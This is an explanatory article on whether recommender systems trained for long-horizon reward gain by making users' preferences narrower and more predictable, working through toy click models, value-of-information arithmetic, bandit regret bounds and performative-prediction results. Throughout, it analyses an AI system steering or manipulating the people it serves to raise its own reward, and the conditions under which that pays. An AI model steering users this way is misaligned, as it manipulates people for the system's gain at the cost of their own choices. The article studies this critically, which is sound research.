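# Making people more predictable as an investment in future reward

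## What is the claim that systems gain by making people predictable?

Much of what people read, watch and buy online reaches them through software that predicts what they will want. The predictions are often wrong, and each mistake loses the company behind the software a click or a sale. The company can reduce these losses by learning more about its users. Some AI researchers argue that the software can also reduce them by changing users so that their wants become narrower, steadier and therefore easier to predict. They argue that this could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Such a change is a form of investment because it may lose some clicks at first and win more later. It is much harder to establish whether any system in use does this.

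### Rewards and horizons

A recommender is software that chooses which items (posts, songs, videos, products) to show a person. Its reward is the number it is trained to increase, such as clicks or watch time. Engineers choose that number, usually as a stand-in for something they care about more, such as revenue.

A recommender's choices today can affect its future rewards, so its designers have to decide how much weight to give those rewards. They do this with a discount factor, g, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With g = 0.9, a click one visit ahead counts as 0.9 of a click now, and a click two visits ahead as 0.81. If g is 0, the system is myopic, meaning it maximizes only the reward of its next action. As g approaches 1, it becomes a long-horizon system, which maximizes reward summed over many future steps, usually through reinforcement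 learning (learning from trial and reward).

According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, a myopic system would do as well as a far-sighted one if each action affected only the reward that directly follows it. Looking ahead helps only when an action also affects later rewards. A recommender's action can do that by revealing something about the person or by changing the person. From here on, "steering" means improving results by changing the person.

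### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that for a recommender that maximizes clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to learn what people like and show it to them. Preferences here are whatever makes a person choose one item over another at a given time. Once they are predictable, the recommender can fill the feed with items the person will very probably click, and revenue rises. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, but the basic argument does not depend on this.

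Russell has repeated the claim with varying degrees of caution. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* rightly ties it to the algorithms' "long-term objective", since a myopic system gains nothing from a later improvement. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations suggest the effect, and that social media companies' secrecy rules out the large experiments that would test it. He cites a study he co-wrote, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It deals with a related incentive, to make preferences easier to satisfy, and says that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. A little over four months after the testimony, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) listed the effect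 among the risks of existing systems without the earlier caution, though the evidence he cites warrants it.

The general worry is older than the book. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) described the curation of a social network's feed as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the system's picture of the world includes an estimate of the user's state of mind. It argued that such a system could learn to manipulate people, much as a bar owner spends money on free salted snacks to sell drinks later. The paper mentions predictability only in passing, as something a system might exploit. For example, the system could trigger a user's predictable habits to tire them out and then sell them an energy drink. Russell added the idea that predictability is itself what the system gains. Franklin (2022), in a set of slides, applies this idea to the system's owner, arguing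 that recommending a narrow selection makes users more predictable, which benefits the owner even where nobody intended it.

### What the argument needs

The argument joins five premises, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. *Reward depends on guessing what a person will choose.* For a recommender that earns clicks this is close to true by design. How much rides on the guess varies, though. On a screen with room for one item a wrong guess earns almost nothing, while a long list lets people find what they want for themselves. The evidence to look for is a comparison between what a system earns when it knows a person's wants and what it earns when it does not.

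2. *Some people are cheaper to guess than others.* Researchers can estimate this from records of choices. One method, which *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews, starts from the entropy of a record, a measure of how varied and irregular it is. A theorem called Fano's inequality then converts the entropy into a ceiling on how often any predictor could be right. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) groups users by how much of their consumption consists of items that few people choose, and finds that those who keep to common items tend to be more predictable. This compares different people. It leaves open whether anything could turn a person of the harder kind into one of the easier kind.

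3. *The system can move people toward the cheaper condition.* Records of choices are not enough here, because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both. Experiments that vary what people see, and then observe what they choose for themselves, can separate the two. Field experiments on live platforms, such as the Spotify one in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), are the natural source. Even an experiment needs careful reading. Someone who discovers a new video channel may reliably click on its next ten episodes, and so become easier to predict, with exactly the tastes they had before.

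4. *The system counts later reward.* The evidence is in how engineers write the objective. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, with long-horizon training a growing trend. A recent example comes from Pinterest, the image-sharing site. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write their ideal objective as a discounted sum over whether the user comes back. Returns are sparse and arrive late, so the deployed system learns from nearer signals that predict them. Its reward for deeper engagement, for instance, adds up the saves and downloads that follow a recommendation, discounted at each step, until the session ends. A change of taste that took months would earn little direct credit in a sum like that, even though the purpose behind it is long-term.

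5. *Training can discover the strategy.* A gain that exists on paper has no effect unless the learning process comes across it. Albanie and colleagues argue from games: a system that learned to play an Atari boxing game found that it could win by trapping its opponent in a corner. But a game gives quick, clear scores over a great many cheap rounds. A slight shift in one person's taste shows up late, mixed with everything else that has happened to that person, and the immediate gain from serving existing tastes could easily swamp it. Simulations can show whether a learner finds the strategy when the simulated people are open to it. For a live system, the telling comparison would be between a long-horizon version and a myopic one.

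A recommender for which the fourth premise fails may still change people. Carroll and colleagues note that even myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. But the reward of such a system would give it no incentive to accept a loss now in order to change people.

### A reader of news and sport

A small example shows what the investment has to achieve. Suppose a site shows one item per visit. On each visit a person wants either news or sport, with equal odds, and the system cannot tell which. The person clicks an item of the wanted kind with probability 0.9 and an item of the other kind with probability 0.1. Whichever it shows, the system earns on average

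0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 clicks a visit.

If the person always wanted news, the system would always show news and earn 0.9. The person wouldn't like a wanted item any more than before, so the whole gain of 0.4 comes from the system no longer having to guess what the person wants.

Now suppose that bringing this change about costs 2 clicks now. No single visit can lose that much, so the 2 clicks stand for several poor visits rolled into one sum, visits on which the system shows material that shifts the person's taste but attracts few clicks. From the next visit on, the system earns an extra 0.4 each time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the value of a constant reward of 1 per step as 1/(1 − g). A stream that starts one step later is worth g times as much, or g/(1 − g). The change therefore pays when

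0.4 × g/(1 − g) > 2,

which means g/(1 − g) > 5, and so g > 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Discount factor g | Present value of the later gain, in clicks | Exceeds the cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | No |
| 5/6 | 2 | Breaks even |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 39.6 | Yes |

If changing the person's taste means giving up reward C to gain d per visit, the threshold is g = C/(C + d). The threshold falls as C gets smaller, and C could be very small. In this example, a system that shows news on every visit earns the same 0.5 as one that mixes the two. If exposure to news were enough to shift the person's taste, C would be 0 and the change would be worthwhile for any g above 0.

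Other assumptions make the investment less worthwhile. If the attempt works on only half of the people, the expected gain at g = 0.9 drops from 3.6 to 1.8 clicks, which is less than the system gives up to make the change. The investment also fails if there is a one-in-ten chance before each later visit that the person never returns. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the gain is worth about 1.7 clicks. A long horizon is therefore not enough to make the investment worthwhile. The result also depends on how many clicks the system gives up, how reliably the change works and how long people stay, and the bare argument supplies none of these figures.

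### Four meanings of "more predictable"

The phrase "making people more predictable" covers four different changes, which the example treats as one. They are worth different amounts to a system, and one of them does not change the person.

A system may predict a person better simply because it has learned their fixed tastes. To a system with no data on them, a person who has always wanted news can seem equally likely to want something else. After a few visits, the system shows news and earns an expected reward of 0.9. This learning can also be an investment, since a far-sighted system might use some visits to test what a new user likes. A dip in clicks followed by a rise therefore doesn't prove that the system steered the user.

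Choice randomness, the variation in a person's choices that remains even when their preferences are known, can also fall. In the example, it is why the person clicks a wanted item nine times in ten instead of every time. Suppose the two click probabilities became 1 and 0. The average reward per visit would rise from 0.9 to 1 for a system that knew which kind the person wanted, but stay at 0.5 for a system that still had to guess. Entropy ceilings like those *Predictability of Complex Systems* reviews do not by themselves separate this randomness from changes in what the person wants, because both make the record of choices more irregular.

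Unpredictability can also mean preference drift, the change in a person's preferences over time. The reader in the example has a preference that flips at random between visits (or, equally, a single broad taste for both kinds), and the system gains when the flipping stops. Slower drift would also help, because if someone wanted news for a month and then sport for a month, the system would miss only a few times around each switch. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies "stationary preferences" as an objective for a recommender. Russell's sentence about changing preferences fits this meaning best.

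Finally, people can become more like one another, which researchers call homogenization. This helps a system predict what people it barely knows will want. If half of all users always want news and the other half always want sport, the system earns 0.5 on a newcomer's first visit, but if everyone wants news, it earns 0.9. By contrast, *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) suggests that consumers with more idiosyncratic preferences may be harder to predict from behavioural data alone.

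Homogenization, which is people becoming more alike, differs from narrowing, which is a fall in the variety of what one person wants or consumes. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) measures the two separately. Intra-user diversity is the variance of each user's own consumption, averaged over all users. Inter-user diversity is the variance, across users, of their individual averages. If news is scored as 0 and sport as 1, a population in which everyone reads equal amounts of both has an intra-user diversity of 0.25 and an inter-user diversity of 0, because all the averages are the same. If half of the people then read only news and the other half only sport, intra-user diversity falls to 0 and inter-user diversity rises to 0.25. Each person has become narrower, and a system that knows each user's history now earns 0.9 a visit instead of 0.5. A recommender could thus get the full gain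 in Russell's argument while making people less alike.

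## What does uncertainty about a person's preferences cost a system?

In the example of news and sport, the site earned 0.5 clicks per visit from a reader whose taste flipped at random, and 0.9 from the same reader once the flipping stopped. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call this difference of 0.4 the cost of uncertainty, which is the amount by which a decision-maker's expected payoff falls short because it must act before learning the true state of the world. It is also called the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most that anyone should pay to learn the state in advance.

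If a person becomes more predictable and nothing else about them changes, the system can gain at most the reward it was losing because it was uncertain about their preferences. That loss therefore limits the system's incentive to make the person more predictable.

### The cost of a guess

Let u(a, s) be the average reward that item a earns when the person is in state s, where the state is what the person wants on this visit. The system cannot observe the state, but it assigns a probability to each possible state, and E is the average weighted by those probabilities.

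A system that must choose before it knows the state can do no better than pick the item with the highest average. It earns max E[u]. A system that knew the state every time would pick the best item for that state and earn E[max u], the best attainable reward. The difference is the cost of uncertainty:

cost of uncertainty = E[max u] − max E[u].

Rearranging gives an identity on which the rest of the argument depends:

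expected reward = best attainable reward − cost of uncertainty.

The identity holds for any system that chooses the best item given what it believes. A system that chooses badly also loses reward for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In the example, one of the two items earns 0.9 whatever the reader wants, so the best attainable reward is 0.9 and the identity becomes 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.4.

The expected reward lost to uncertainty is never negative. In each state, the best item for that state earns at least as much as any given item a. Averaging over the states shows that E[u(a)] is at most E[max u]. This holds for every item, including the one with the highest average. The loss is zero only when a single item is best in every state with nonzero probability.

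The odds need not be even. Let w be the probability that the reader wants news. Each wrong guess loses 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 clicks. The site guesses the likelier kind, and is wrong with whichever of w and 1 − w is smaller. Its cost of uncertainty is therefore

0.8 × min(w, 1 − w).

That comes to 0.4 at even odds, 0.24 at 70 to 30 and 0.08 at 90 to 10. Frankel and Kamenica derive the same triangular shape for any choice between two actions, each of which is best in one of two states. In the symmetric case here, each percentage point away from even odds benefits the site by the same amount, so the site gains even if the reader never becomes wholly predictable.

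At odds of 90 to 10, entropy is still 47% of its value at even odds, while the expected loss in clicks has dropped to 20%. Frankel and Kamenica prove that entropy measures the loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem, as does any concave function that is zero under certainty. But that problem differs from the one facing a site that earns clicks on one of two items. Ranking people by the entropy of their choices therefore doesn't necessarily rank them by how many clicks a recommender loses to uncertainty about them.

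### When not knowing costs nothing

Suppose the site also has a story so big that the reader clicks it with probability 0.9 in either mood. The site can show that story and earn 0.9, so uncertainty about the reader's mood remains but doesn't reduce what the site earns. In general, information is valuable for a decision only to the extent that it reduces the chance of choosing wrongly. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health modellers deciding which studies are worth paying for.

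Adding a mediocre compromise also reduces the cost of uncertainty. Suppose the reader clicks some third item with probability 0.7 in either mood. The best attainable reward is still 0.9, but the site can now be sure of averaging 0.7, so the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The site achieves this by adding to its catalogue, without learning anything about the reader or changing them. How much a recommender stands to gain from predictable people therefore depends partly on what else it has to show.

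A person's choices can also be hard to predict because they don't much mind which option they get. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, a paper on home assistants, that someone may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may find several equally acceptable. A program could please such a person even though it would be bad at forecasting their choices.

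Swings that affect every item alike are harmless for a similar reason. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) simulated a choice between two options whose rewards rose and fell together rapidly, while the difference between them changed slowly. In the plotted run, the better option changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The losses of the learning algorithms tested depended on how fast the difference changed, and hardly at all on the shared swings. By the same logic, if a reader clicks on everything more at weekends, the number of clicks is hard to forecast, but deciding what to show them is no harder than before.

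### Learning a taste or changing it

A system can reduce the 0.4 clicks it loses per visit to uncertainty by learning what the person wants or by steering them. Any part of that loss it recovers through learning leaves less to recover through steering.

Suppose a reader always wants the same kind of item, either news or sport, and the two are equally likely at first. The expected loss on the first visit is then 0.4. If the site shows news, a reader who wants news clicks nine times in ten, and a reader who wants sport clicks one time in ten. A click therefore moves the odds to 9 to 1 for news, and no click moves them to 9 to 1 for sport. Either way, the site's next choice is wrong with probability 0.1, so the expected loss on the second visit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

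The expected loss is still 0.08 on the third visit. The second response either confirms the site's guess or cancels the first response and brings the odds back to even, so the site gains nothing by switching. As Frankel and Kamenica stress, news that leaves the best action unchanged has no value, even when it shifts beliefs a long way. The site can have a reason to switch only after a third response, and the loss shrinks quickly from then on.

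| Visit | Expected loss if the taste is fixed | Expected loss if the taste changes at random on every visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 each | 0.4 each |
| 4 and 5 | 0.022 each | 0.4 each |
| 6 and 7 | 0.007 each | 0.4 each |
| All visits, without end | 0.625 in total | No limit |

Now suppose that the site uses the first visit to turn this reader into someone who always wants news. From the second visit on, it saves the clicks it would have lost while learning the reader's taste, which total 0.625 − 0.4 = 0.225. The gain is never larger than that, however long the reader stays and however heavily the system weighs the future. The change lost the site 2 clicks in the earlier example, so no discount factor makes it a good investment for a reader with a fixed taste.

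The example makes learning look easier than it may be in practice, because a click on news and a missing click on sport are equally good evidence. The site therefore never has to show an item it rates lower just to learn about the person. With a catalogue of millions, a system may have to try many poor items before it finds a person's favourites, and the loss during learning can be large. Steering a person whose taste is fixed but hard to discover could then save more than 0.225 clicks. If the system eventually learns the taste, the saving still stops growing at that point.

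The right-hand column of the table describes a different reader, whose taste changes at random on every visit with no cue to reveal it. Past clicks don't help the site predict the reader's current taste, so it loses 0.4 clicks on every visit, however much data it collects. Of the two methods, only steering works here. With g = 0.9, stopping the changes from the next visit on is worth the 3.6 clicks calculated earlier, sixteen times the most that the site could save by steering a reader whose taste is fixed.

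Most people presumably fall between these two readers. Suppose the taste persists from one visit to the next but flips with probability 0.1. Even a site that knew what the reader wanted last time would guess wrong one time in ten, so it would lose at least 0.08 clicks a visit for as long as the reader stays. Steering can remove this loss, but learning cannot. Its present value is at least 0.72 clicks at g = 0.9. The loss arises because the flips are unpredictable, since a reader who switched on every visit would be as easy to serve as one who never switched.

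Engineers distinguish uncertainty that comes from too little data ("epistemic") from variability inherent in the thing they are predicting ("aleatoric"). An and colleagues argue that a home assistant should respond differently to each. If it knows little about a user, it should ask. If it has watched the user for a long time and their choices still vary, more questions will only annoy them, and the assistant might do better to rotate among acceptable options or pick the action that is easiest to undo. The paper proposes this approach but does not test it. It also does not consider that an assistant maximizing long-run reward could try to reduce the user's inherent variability. The assistant would gain most from doing so where that variability leads it to make serious mistakes.

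The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the system can observe. As An and colleagues note, people may decide on grounds that the assistant has no access to. A reader who wants sport whenever their team has just played looks erratic unless the site uses the fixture list, which makes the pattern predictable. The site could invest in a richer data feed instead of steering this reader, and the data feed may well be cheaper. A messy record of clicks is therefore not enough to judge how strong the incentive to steer is. One also needs to know how much of the apparent randomness richer data would explain.

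### A taste that drifts

Two kinds of item make a crude model of taste. Many preferences lie on a scale, such as how long a video someone likes or how much politics they want in their feed. Let x be the person's preferred point on the scale and a the point the system chooses, and suppose the reward falls with the square of the miss:

reward = B − (a − x)².

The reward is B − (a − x)², where B is the best attainable reward. If the system's belief about x has mean m and variance V, then the average of (a − x)² is V + (a − m)². The system should therefore choose a = m, which gives an expected reward of B − V. Each unit of variance removed adds one unit of expected reward. Frankel and Kamenica give this as an example where the cost of uncertainty equals the variance.

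Preferences now drift as a random walk, so between visits x moves by a random step with mean zero and variance q. On each visit the system observes x plus noise of variance r. This noise includes choice randomness, since a single choice is only a rough sign of what a person prefers. If the steps and the noise are normally distributed, the best predictor is the Kalman filter, which averages the old estimate with the new observation, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

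Let P be the variance of the system's prediction just before a visit. The observation reduces it to Pr/(P + r). The person's next step then adds q. Once the process has settled down, these two changes bring the variance back to where it started:

P = Pr/(P + r) + q.

Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, whose positive root is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

The variance approaches this value steadily from any starting point, according to TU Berlin's textbook section *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE*. The formula is a special case of one derived in Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *ECE531 Homework Assignment Number 10 Solution* (2011), which also covers quantities that tend to return to an average. With q = r = 1, the variance is 1.48 if the person's taste keeps only nine tenths of any deviation from its average from one visit to the next, and 1.62 if the taste wanders freely.

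| Step variance q | Noise variance r | Prediction variance P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Making the person steadier by cutting q from 1 to 0.25 lowers the expected loss per visit by 0.98, while reducing the observation noise by the same factor lowers it by only 0.41. Even perfect observation leaves P equal to q, because the person's preferences have changed since the system last observed them. With these numbers, better measurement of past behaviour can lower the loss from 1.62 to 1 at most, and only a steadier person can lower it further.

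If q were zero, the system would have nothing to steer, and its variance would keep shrinking as it gathered observations. Starting from a variance of 1 and with r = 1, it would be 1/2 after one observation, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The person's taste is fixed here, as in the news-and-sport example, so learning still drives the loss toward zero, but more slowly.

With the same discounting as before, a constant gain of 0.98 from a steadier person, starting at the next visit, is worth 0.98 × g/(1 − g), or 8.8 units of reward at g = 0.9. That slightly overstates the benefit, because the variance takes a few visits to fall. The variance is 0.87 on the first visit after the change, 0.71 on the second and 0.67 on the third. Allowing for this delay, the change is worth about 8.5 units, so a system with this discount factor would gain by giving up any smaller amount of reward to bring it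 about.

How long the effect lasts matters far more than the delay. If the person's preferences start drifting as before after five visits, the value drops from 8.5 to about 3.5. To measure this incentive in a real recommender, a researcher would need to know how long any change in taste lasts, as well as how large it is.

The model assumes that the system observes x on every visit, whatever it shows. A real recommender has less information, because it observes how people respond only to the items it chose. Min and Russo describe an algorithm for a setting like this, in which the appeal of each item drifts separately. After each visit, the algorithm becomes more certain about the item it showed and less certain about all the others. Drift is harder to track in this setting because the system can't check every item on each visit.

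### What the entropy bounds show

The calculations so far use small invented cases. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proves a theorem that covers a wide class of learning problems and at first appears to support the idea that predictable people are worth more to a system. The theorem is about regret, the total reward a system loses compared with one that always takes the best action. It applies to Thompson sampling, a popular method in which the probability of choosing an action equals the probability, given current evidence, that the action is the best one.

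The proof starts from a quantity called the information ratio. This is the square of the expected regret on one visit, divided by the information that the visit yields about which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly the cost per bit of information. If the ratio never exceeds some number G, the regret on any visit is at most the square root of G times the information gained. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits the sum over T visits to the square root of G × T × the total information gained. The system cannot gain more information about the best action than was missing at the start, and the missing amount is H, the entropy of the system's initial belief about which action is best. So

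expected regret over T visits ≤ √(G × H × T).

The bound is lower when there is less uncertainty at the start. Russo and Van Roy show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most half the number of actions, so with two actions it is at most 1.

The bound is loose for the reader with a fixed taste. At even odds, H is 0.69 (in natural-logarithm units), and the bound over 100 visits is 8.3 clicks. If the site starts out 90% sure of the reader's taste, H is 0.33 and the bound falls to 5.7. But a site that always shows the more likely item loses only 0.625 clicks at even odds and 0.225 when it starts out 90% sure, over any number of visits. Thompson sampling does somewhat worse because it sometimes tries the less likely item, but it never loses more than twice as much. The bound is correct, and it falls when the actual loss falls, but its size gives almost no indication of how much this site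 stands to lose.

Higher entropy can even go with a smaller loss. Suppose one of ten items earns 0.51 clicks and the other nine earn 0.50, and the system has no idea which is the better one. The entropy is 2.3, more than three times that of an even choice between news and sport, but the system loses only 0.009 clicks to uncertainty on the first visit, compared with 0.4 for news and sport.

An upper bound on the loss can fall while the loss itself stays the same. A better proof is enough to lower the bound, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) showed for problems in which reward is a linear function of an action's features. Showing that higher entropy forces a system to lose more requires a lower bound. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depended on the system's initial beliefs, and called finding one an important direction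 for the field. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) fills part of this gap with lower bounds that depend on how much information a system accumulates, and others for problems where the initial entropy is limited. These bounds concern the hardest problems in a class, though, and an individual user may be much easier to serve.

The theorem also falls short of an argument for steering in two other ways. First, H describes the system's initial belief, so old data about a person can lower it just as well as a change in the person can. Russo and Van Roy offer the result partly as a way to understand the benefit of historical data. Second, regret measures only the shortfall from the best attainable reward. If steering left a reader so bored that they clicked every item with probability 0.3, regret would be zero, but the site would earn less than the 0.5 it earned before.

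Min and Russo extend the analysis to changing environments, which are closer to the case where steering matters most. They replace the initial entropy with an entropy rate, the amount of new uncertainty about the best action that arises in each period. The rate is low when the best action rarely changes or changes on a predictable schedule. When the best action changes too fast to track, they suggest that a system should instead follow a steadier rule that does well enough. The site with the randomly flipping reader does this when it shows news on every visit and gets 0.5.

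They also prove that for some problems with k actions, where the same action stays best for T periods on average, every algorithm loses at least a constant times √(k/T) per period. Thompson sampling comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit. If the best action stayed the same for four times as long, the unavoidable loss would be about half as large. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that steadier preferences are worth more to a system.

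Some of the instability comes from the content rather than from people. One of Min and Russo's examples uses records from the front page of Yahoo, where editors kept between 19 and 25 articles available at a time and each article stayed for 17.9 hours on average. Every new article arrives with an unknown click rate, so a recommender has to keep experimenting to find out which ones are good, even if its readers never change.

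Both theorems also assume that the system does not steer people. Russo and Van Roy fix the probabilities that link actions to outcomes, while Min and Russo let the state change but assume that the system's actions don't affect how it changes. Their results can compare a system that serves steady people with one that serves erratic people, but they don't describe a system whose recommendations make people steadier or more erratic.

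## Can a predictor improve by changing the people it predicts?

Research on performative prediction studies systems whose predictions change people. It mostly concerns accuracy rather than clicks, and a common measure of error is the squared difference between a prediction and what then happens, averaged over people. A predictor can reduce this error by modelling people's behaviour better or by making their behaviour easier to predict.

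*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be jammed and the jam never forms. Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field. A site prominently displays a video it expects a visitor to like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

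Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on the data that people produce while model φ is in use. The performative risk of θ is R(θ, θ), its error on the data that people produce in response to θ itself. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits this risk in two:

performative risk of θ = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

If φ is the current model, the first term is the new model's error on people as they behave now, which a company can estimate from its records. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by people's response to the new model. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls reducing the first term "learning" and exploiting the second "steering". Steering in this sense includes any change in behaviour, even one that leaves preferences unchanged, such as a click that someone makes only because an item moved up the page.

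### Retraining and exaggeration

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a site that predicts whether readers will click a political story. Suppose the site has two equally large groups of readers. If it forecasts 50% for everyone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second click. Raising or lowering a group's forecast by one percentage point moves its click rate 0.3 points in the same direction, perhaps because the site displays the story more or less prominently.

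A model trained on the first data forecasts a 60% click rate for the first group. The group responds by clicking 63% of the time, so the next model forecasts 63%, and the click rate rises to 63.9%. Each round closes 70% of the remaining gap to 64.3%, where the click rate settles. The second group's click rate moves to 35.7% in the same way. Retraining then returns the same model, so the model is performatively stable. Although every round of training treated the readers' behaviour as fixed, the readers ended up slightly easier to predict than at the start.

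The stable model is not the most accurate one available. The table shows the error for the first group. The second group has the same error because its forecasts and click rates mirror those of the first.

| Forecast | Actual click rate | Error from randomness in clicking | Error from a wrong forecast | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 63% | 0.233 | 0.001 | 0.234 |
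| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.225 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.202 | 0.032 | 0.234 |

The model that forecasts 75% for the first group and 25% for the second is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest error once people have responded to its forecasts. Those forecasts are off by 7.5 percentage points, but the exaggeration moves people further from even odds, and the drop in randomness reduces the error by more than the wrong forecasts add to it. This resembles the trade-off in Russell's argument, with accuracy in place of clicks.

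Retraining would not produce this model. On data from readers responding to the stable model, the 75% forecast has an error of 0.241, against 0.230 for the stable model, so a company that compared the two on past records would keep the stable one. The advantage of the 75% forecast comes entirely from the steering term, which is −0.016. To discover that advantage, the company would need live experiments or an explicit model of how people respond. Hardt and colleagues list both as ways to optimize the full performative risk.

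If readers moved away from forecasts, as drivers do, the most accurate policy would be the opposite one. With the response reversed to −0.3, the best forecast for the first group is 56.25%, which understates its click rate of 58.1%. This forecast makes the readers slightly harder to predict than the neutral 50% forecast does. So even a predictor that fully accounts for its influence does not always make people more predictable.

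Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in people. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, which limits how much a company could gain by steering people instead of just retraining.

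*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how much the two can differ in other cases. Perdomo revisits the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them changes the economy. He proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's responses change abruptly as the forecast changes. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. For yes-or-no outcomes, such forecasts are also performatively stable.

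But calibrated forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that picks at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25, the largest possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens. Perdomo adds that the data from a calibrated forecaster can look as if the forecaster had no influence. A good calibration record is therefore not evidence that a predictor leaves people unchanged.

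All these results assume that a given model always produces the same behaviour, whatever models came before it. Musical taste presumably does depend on earlier models, since it builds up over years of listening. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends its analysis to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, with music playlists as an example. History matters especially for the investment argument, because performative risk compares models by their error after people have responded and so leaves out whatever a system loses while changing them.

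### How far a firm can move people

The definition of performative prediction is very broad, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) acknowledges, and it covers an election forecast that sways a few voters as well as an app that reroutes a city's traffic. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how large the influence is. Hardt and colleagues measure this with what they call performative power. An investigator chooses a population, something to measure about each person (such as hours spent watching one genre) and a set of actions the firm could take. Then

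P is the largest average distance that any of the firm's possible actions could create between what each person does now and what they would do after the action.

The paper proves that P limits the gain from steering. If a firm trains a model on current data in the ordinary way, the model's performative risk exceeds that of the best possible model by at most 4LP, where L is the most that the error can change when the data move by one unit of distance. Each action moves people by at most P on average, so the populations that result from any two models differ by at most 2P. Evaluating a model on the wrong population can therefore misstate its error by at most 2LP. This can make the ordinary model look better than it is and the best model look worse, which gives 4LP in total. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, perfect steering lowers the firm's risk by at most 0.04 compared with ordinary training.

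Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the two kinds of firm to price takers and price makers in economics. They also note that the bound need not be tight. A firm might be able to change people's behaviour a lot, but only to behaviour that is just as hard to predict, so its power would not make its predictions more accurate.

Hardt and colleagues then ask what makes P large, using a model in which people deliberately adapt to a firm's rule. A video creator, for instance, might change the length of their videos to rank higher. In this model, people adapt only if the cost of adapting is no more than the extra benefit they would get from a favourable decision compared with their best alternative. Market conditions also affect the firm's power.

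- *Monopoly.* A single firm can have substantial power, because people will bear costs up to the full value of the service to satisfy its rule.
- *Outside options.* A better alternative reduces what people will put up with. If the alternative is as good as the service, the firm has no power.
- *Personalization.* A single rule for everyone has no effect on people who already satisfy it or who are too far from satisfying it. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push everyone as far as they are willing to go.
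- *Competition.* If two firms offer perfect substitutes and everyone chooses the better offer, each firm's power at equilibrium is zero, counting only actions that don't lose it money.

The competition result is the most reassuring of the four, but it fits creators better than viewers. A creator can tell when a rule is too burdensome and leave, while a viewer whose taste shifts gradually may never compare rival services by how they affect taste. Hardt and colleagues point out that people tend to stay with one platform and can become addicted, and that standard measures of market power miss this. The definition of P still applies to such viewers, but the proof that competition reduces it to zero doesn't cover them.

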